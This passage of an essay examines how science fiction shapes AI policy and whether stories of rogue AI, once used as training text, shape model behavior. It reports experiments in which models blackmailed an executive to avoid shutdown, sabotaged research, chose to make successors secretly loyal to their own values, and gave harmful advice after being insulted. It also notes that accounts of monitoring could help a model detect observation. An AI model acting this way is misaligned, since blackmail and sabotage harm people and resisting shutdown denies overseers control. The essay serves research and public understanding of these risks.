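| *Prey* | Yes, committee staff and at least one member | Loosely; Joy and Drexler fit as well or better | Little sign of it |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes, like almost everyone | The name fits, but the arguments come from the laws of war | Probably not |
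| *Mission: Impossible* | Yes, Biden watched it | In two places, both also in the news | Probably not |

*WarGames* is the strongest case partly because its plot was easy to check. Reagan asked a factual question about existing computers, which a general could answer in a week, whereas nobody could have told Biden that quickly whether an AI would one day turn on its makers.

### Dismissing a warning as science fiction

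Politicians also use fiction for the opposite purpose, to dismiss warnings. In March 2023 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, told The New York Times that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that AI's chief dangers would not come from evil robots with lasers in their eyes.

Twenty years earlier, members of Congress had responded to concerns about nanotechnology in the same way. Hall said at the April 2003 hearing, and again on the House floor in May, that some of the concerns seemed to belong to science fiction. Sherwood Boehlert, the committee's chairman, called grey goo the "most extravagant fear" about the technology and said he did not share it. Smith accused campaign groups of blurring the line between legitimate risks and "imaginary science fiction".

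In March 1983, the day after Reagan proposed a defense against nuclear missiles, Senator Edward Kennedy mocked the plan as "Star Wars", and the name stuck. Three months later, Reagan told members of Congress the plot of *WarGames*, and Kaplan describes some of them raising their eyebrows or hiding smiles. The Pentagon's specialists had known for years about the weakness shown in the film.

Yudkowsky's objection to fictional evidence also applies to these dismissals, but "science fiction" can be fair shorthand for an argument. Hall had such an argument available, because physicists and chemists had explained why the swarm in *Prey* could not fly or feed as Crichton describes. He also used the phrase to separate unlikely dangers from likely ones, and then discussed the health effects of very small particles, which he wanted researchers to study.

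Smith was less careful, and in the same passage as his remark about science fiction he complained that some groups called nanotechnology "the next asbestos". That comparison is about what happens when people inhale tiny fibers or particles, not about hunting robots. The danger of inhaling them was close to Colvin's main worry and was one of the reasons for the hearing. A politician can use a famous story about a technology to discredit warnings about unrelated risks from the same technology.

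Obernolte was right about the lasers, but his remark carries a similar risk for AI. A colleague who took it too broadly might conclude that no serious person worries about losing control of software.

### Do accounts of AI risk narrow the choices?

Some researchers think the influence of stories on policy goes deeper than particular films. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, study what scholars call sociotechnical imaginaries, which are visions of the future that a group shares and that guide its decisions about technology. These visions appear in manifestos and government strategies as well as in fiction. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps:

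| Text | The future it expects | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| "The Problem" (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Superintelligent AI destroys humanity unless governments act quickly | A global "off switch" for its development |
| "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen | Technology and markets bring abundance unless regulators obstruct them | Freedom to build |
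| "Research Philosophy" (2022), by the Distributed AI Research Institute | AI deepens existing injustice unless communities resist | Research led by the people it affects, and a right to refuse harmful systems |

The first text is closest to Crichton's plots, in which people build something they cannot control. Andreessen uses fiction in the opposite way, associating his critics with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, according to Oldenburg and Papyshev.

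Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each of the three texts mistakenly treats the future as nearly settled and its own remedy as the only way to change it. They argue that a government that accepts one of these accounts stops considering other options. For example, a government that expects extinction will see only central control as adequate and a rule about biased hiring software as trivial, while one that expects abundance will see almost any rule as sabotage.

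They see the same habit in policy. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, as if a system's dangers will stay the same wherever people use it. Biden's executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, on the assumption that bigger models are more dangerous. Trump's order of January 2025 treats AI as a race that the United States has to win, and so treats safety rules as obstacles.

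This is a useful description of how people argue about AI, but it is weak evidence that the stories caused the policies. Oldenburg and Papyshev match texts to laws by their resemblance, which is the third condition of the test for influence. They say it is unclear whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, media coverage or some other route, and they recommend interviews to find out. Carpenter's research on the weapons campaign shows how resemblance can mislead, because anyone judging that campaign by its name would greatly overestimate Hollywood's influence on it.

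Some of the policies also have simpler explanations. A regulator who wants to know about a powerful model before its release needs something to measure, and the computation used to train it is one of the few things available. An official could choose a computation threshold for that reason, without believing any story about where AI is heading.

The charge of fatalism is also only partly fair. "This will end in disaster unless we stop it" is a conditional forecast, and people who make it usually think stopping is possible. Malcolm's claim in *Jurassic Park* is more fatalistic, because he says the park will fail no matter who runs it. Still, a conditional forecast can leave out too many possibilities if it includes only one way to avoid disaster, and this is the stronger part of Oldenburg and Papyshev's criticism.

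They would prefer governments to set the grand narratives aside, watch what AI systems do, and adjust the rules as evidence comes in. This would work well for harms that appear early and can be repaired. A benefits agency that discovers its software is rejecting eligible applicants can correct the software and compensate them. The approach works less well for irreversible failures, which were Crichton's reason in 2002 for wanting rules on self-copying machines before the first accident. To choose between the two approaches, governments have to estimate how much warning a failure would give and whether anyone could still correct it, before they have seen the worst outcomes.

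## Whether stories of rogue AI shape AI systems trained on them

Stories about AI also end up in the text that developers use to train AI. A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text from websites and books. Developers then train it further, with example conversations and rewards, to behave like a helpful assistant. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's finding in The Atlantic that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

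To predict the next line of a story about a computer that is about to be switched off, a model has to learn how such computers usually act. Suppose a company later puts an assistant built from that model in charge of its email, and one message says that somebody plans to shut it down. If the assistant's training after pretraining covered situations like this, it will probably act as it was taught. If not, it may fall back on pretraining and do what an AI usually does at this point in a text, which in famous films is often to fight back.

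Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment is behavior that goes against what an AI system's developers intend, and the hypothesis is that training systems on descriptions of it makes them more likely to behave that way. These descriptions appear in fiction and in the work of safety researchers and journalists, who also write about AIs that deceive people or resist shutdown.

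### Training on good and bad examples

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test, described in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several models from scratch on different text. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The training text came to about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

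The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behave badly (for one model) or well (for the other). These documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plot summaries. For a fourth model, they removed most text about AI.

They then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer to the 2,671 questions on which the researchers had based the synthetic documents.

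| Training text | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad examples added only in the last tenth | 67% | 45% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 13% |

Before later training, the good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. They also reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40 to 6 percent on 1,503 textbook questions that had no matching documents. Adding bad examples throughout made no difference on those questions. Even the rise from 45 to 51 percent is hard to interpret, because guessing would score 50 percent.

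About three-fifths of the improvement from good examples remained after later training. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned answer 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

The synthetic examples of bad AI had a less predictable effect. The model trained on them throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the ordinary model, perhaps because familiarity with bad behavior made that behavior easier to target in later training. The examples did lasting harm only when the researchers added them late.

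Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller gaps. The models were also tested on choosing between two written answers, which is much easier than acting in a realistic situation. Models of this size cannot act in realistic situations well enough to be tested that way.

### Blackmail in Anthropic's experiments

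Anthropic had already tested larger models in such situations. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known scenario, in which an AI with access to a fictional company's email discovers that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, and models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in about 80 percent. The researchers designed the scenario to put the models under pressure, and Anthropic says it has not seen this behavior in real use.

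Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, the behavior might have carried over from training for other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training at the time was ordinary chat, while the scenarios let the model take actions such as sending email.

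One piece of evidence comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude, and much more often when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training had taught the model to associate good behavior with the character of Claude, and that under another name it relied more on its general expectations of AIs.

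The researchers next tried to change those expectations. They trained a model on 14 million tokens of fiction in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less often in the tests. A larger mix of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In separate experiments, the benefit of documents about the constitution lasted through further training with rewards.

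These results are good evidence that text of this kind can change how a model acts, even in situations the text doesn't describe. They are much weaker evidence about what caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. For example, in the same research, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises people about ethical dilemmas, and average misbehavior across three tests fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent. That drop doesn't show that Claude blackmailed people because its pretraining contained too little advice of this kind.

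*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter public account, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Anthropic's researchers have since found other concerning behavior in new simulated settings, so the perfect scores do not show that the underlying problem is gone.

### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

Anthropic's accounts of the cause differ. In the shorter one, the company said only that the behavior came from the pretrained model. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely learned" its expectations of AIs from science fiction. On X, the company said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

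News outlets mostly reported the strongest version of the claim, that fiction was to blame. Ars Technica put it in a headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), and IFLScience also presented fiction as the problem. The Next Web wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do", though it added that the explanation might be incomplete. Silicon Canals was more careful and pointed out that the experiments had not isolated science fiction as the cause.

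Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues removed published science fiction from the training text and measured the difference. Tice and colleagues came closest, by training a model without most of the text about AI. Their filter caught HAL 9000 and Skynet, but also the names of AI companies and safety organizations and technical terms such as "LLM" (large language model). It flagged more than 9 percent of the pretraining text, including a news report about a university discussion of military ethics. Before further training, the filtered model chose the misaligned answer 14 percentage points less often than the ordinary one, but the gap then shrank to about four points. Nobody knows how much of either gap was due to fiction.

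The main published criticism is *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a May 2026 post by Simon Lermen on the forum LessWrong. Hyperstition is the idea that describing something helps bring it about. Lermen accepts that pretraining influences behavior but objects to the specific claim about evil AI. In the comments, he offers two other explanations that fit the same results. The model may have learned from the many stories in which people blackmail other people, and acted like an employee about to lose his job. Alternatively, training with rewards may have given it a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could have suppressed the behavior.

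One of Lermen's readers replied that the experiments are useful evidence because they show that changing what a model learns before its later training has a lasting effect on its behavior. This is a fair defense of the claim about pretraining. But the reader agreed that the experiments don't prove that stories about misaligned AI were the cause, and suspected that the artificial scenario also had a large effect. The scenario included both a threat and a secret affair, which together strongly suggest blackmail.

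Stories without any AI in them can affect an assistant trained on them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character is insulted and begins to give subtly harmful advice. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations with insults.

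The researchers also found that the assistant was more likely to copy characters who resembled it, picking up odd habits more often from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. If this holds for ordinary fiction, HAL 9000, a courteous assistant until it turns on the crew, might be a worse influence than the Terminator. Crichton's Gunslinger, which barely speaks and never explains itself, would offer even less to copy. Nobody has tested these characters, and a model trained on billions of documents that include a few films may respond quite differently from one trained on thousands of nearly identical stories.

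OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports the result that fits the press claim least well. OpenAI trained a much more capable model on the synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues, then trained it further in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On the original questions, good examples still helped and bad ones still hurt, but both effects were smaller. In more realistic tests of chat and tool use, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved alike.

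On OpenAI's blackmail test, the model trained on good examples did best, but the one trained on bad examples also did substantially better than a model trained on neither. OpenAI's researchers had no firm explanation, but they suggest that documents about AI misbehavior, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, make the subject more noticeable to the model and help it learn good behavior later. The result shows that training on more text about bad AI does not necessarily lead to more blackmail. However, the models in this experiment had no safety training, and all of them had already learned from ordinary web text, so the result does not rule out a harmful influence from science fiction.

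A direct test would compare two models trained identically, except that one was trained without published fiction about AI. Adding a third model, trained without stories about human blackmailers, would help distinguish Lermen's explanation from Anthropic's. The amount of computing required probably explains why nobody has published such a test. The small models trained by Tice and colleagues each took about 20,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, and a model capable of the email scenario would need far more.

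Pretraining is a likely source of the blackmail, since the model must have learned somewhere what blackmail is and when people use it. Science fiction may have contributed, but the published experiments do not measure how much.

### Blaming the writers

The claim quickly led to an argument about who was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk replied to Anthropic's post, "So it was Yud's fault?" and then added, "Maybe me too." "Yud" is Yudkowsky, who had objected to treating films as evidence about AI.

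Vermes, in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, accused Anthropic of blaming the internet instead of taking responsibility for its model. Lermen agrees that the developer is responsible. He argues that most authors had no idea anyone would train AI on their stories, and that a company that knew such stories were dangerous and used them anyway would be at fault. He acknowledges that Anthropic never explicitly blamed writers, but says that many people took that message from the post and that the company did not correct them.

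Anthropic's technical account partly answers the charge, because it attributes the blackmail to gaps in the company's own safety training. The post on X also said that later training "wasn't making it better". The headlines left out this admission, which matters because Anthropic could fix its training but has no control over seventy years of published stories.

Other experiments suggest that later training can override what a model learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for managing trading ships. They then trained it on examples in which the charter and profit favored the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 2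 percent of the examples with ones that favored profit, the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter when asked.

This finding should reassure novelists, since a small amount of later training might undo the influence of stories about rogue AI. Developers have less reason to be reassured, because a few careless examples could just as easily undo the influence of stories about well-behaved AI.

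### Should people stop describing AI failure?

The case for restraint is that text about AI affects models, at least in some conditions, and that people keep writing new stories about evil machines. A writer might do a little good by making a fictional AI trustworthy instead of treacherous. The argument is more persuasive for some technical writing. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when somebody is watching, and they suggest filtering out especially harmful material.

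Asking people to stay silent is still a poor remedy. The existing stories would remain, so one more novel would barely affect a model, but it could matter to readers. Researchers and companies also have to describe failures to fix them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their 2026 incidents describe AIs misbehaving, and they may well end up in training data.

Developers choose the training text, so they have cheaper and more effective options than a ban on describing AI failure. Tice and colleagues generated about a billion tokens of synthetic documents for roughly $500, and found that adding examples of AI behaving well reduced misaligned answers far more than removing text about AI did. These examples often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so a ban could make some of the most useful training text harder to write.

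Lermen cautiously favors leaving stories about psychotic AIs such as Skynet out of pretraining but keeping essays that explain why a machine might seek power. He doubts that developers could remove the idea of seeking power, because history is full of stronger groups overpowering weaker ones, and an AI connected to the internet could find whatever was left out. He also argues that a system much more intelligent than people would not need a story to discover that power is useful. If he is right, better stories might improve the behavior of current models without solving the problem for much more capable ones.
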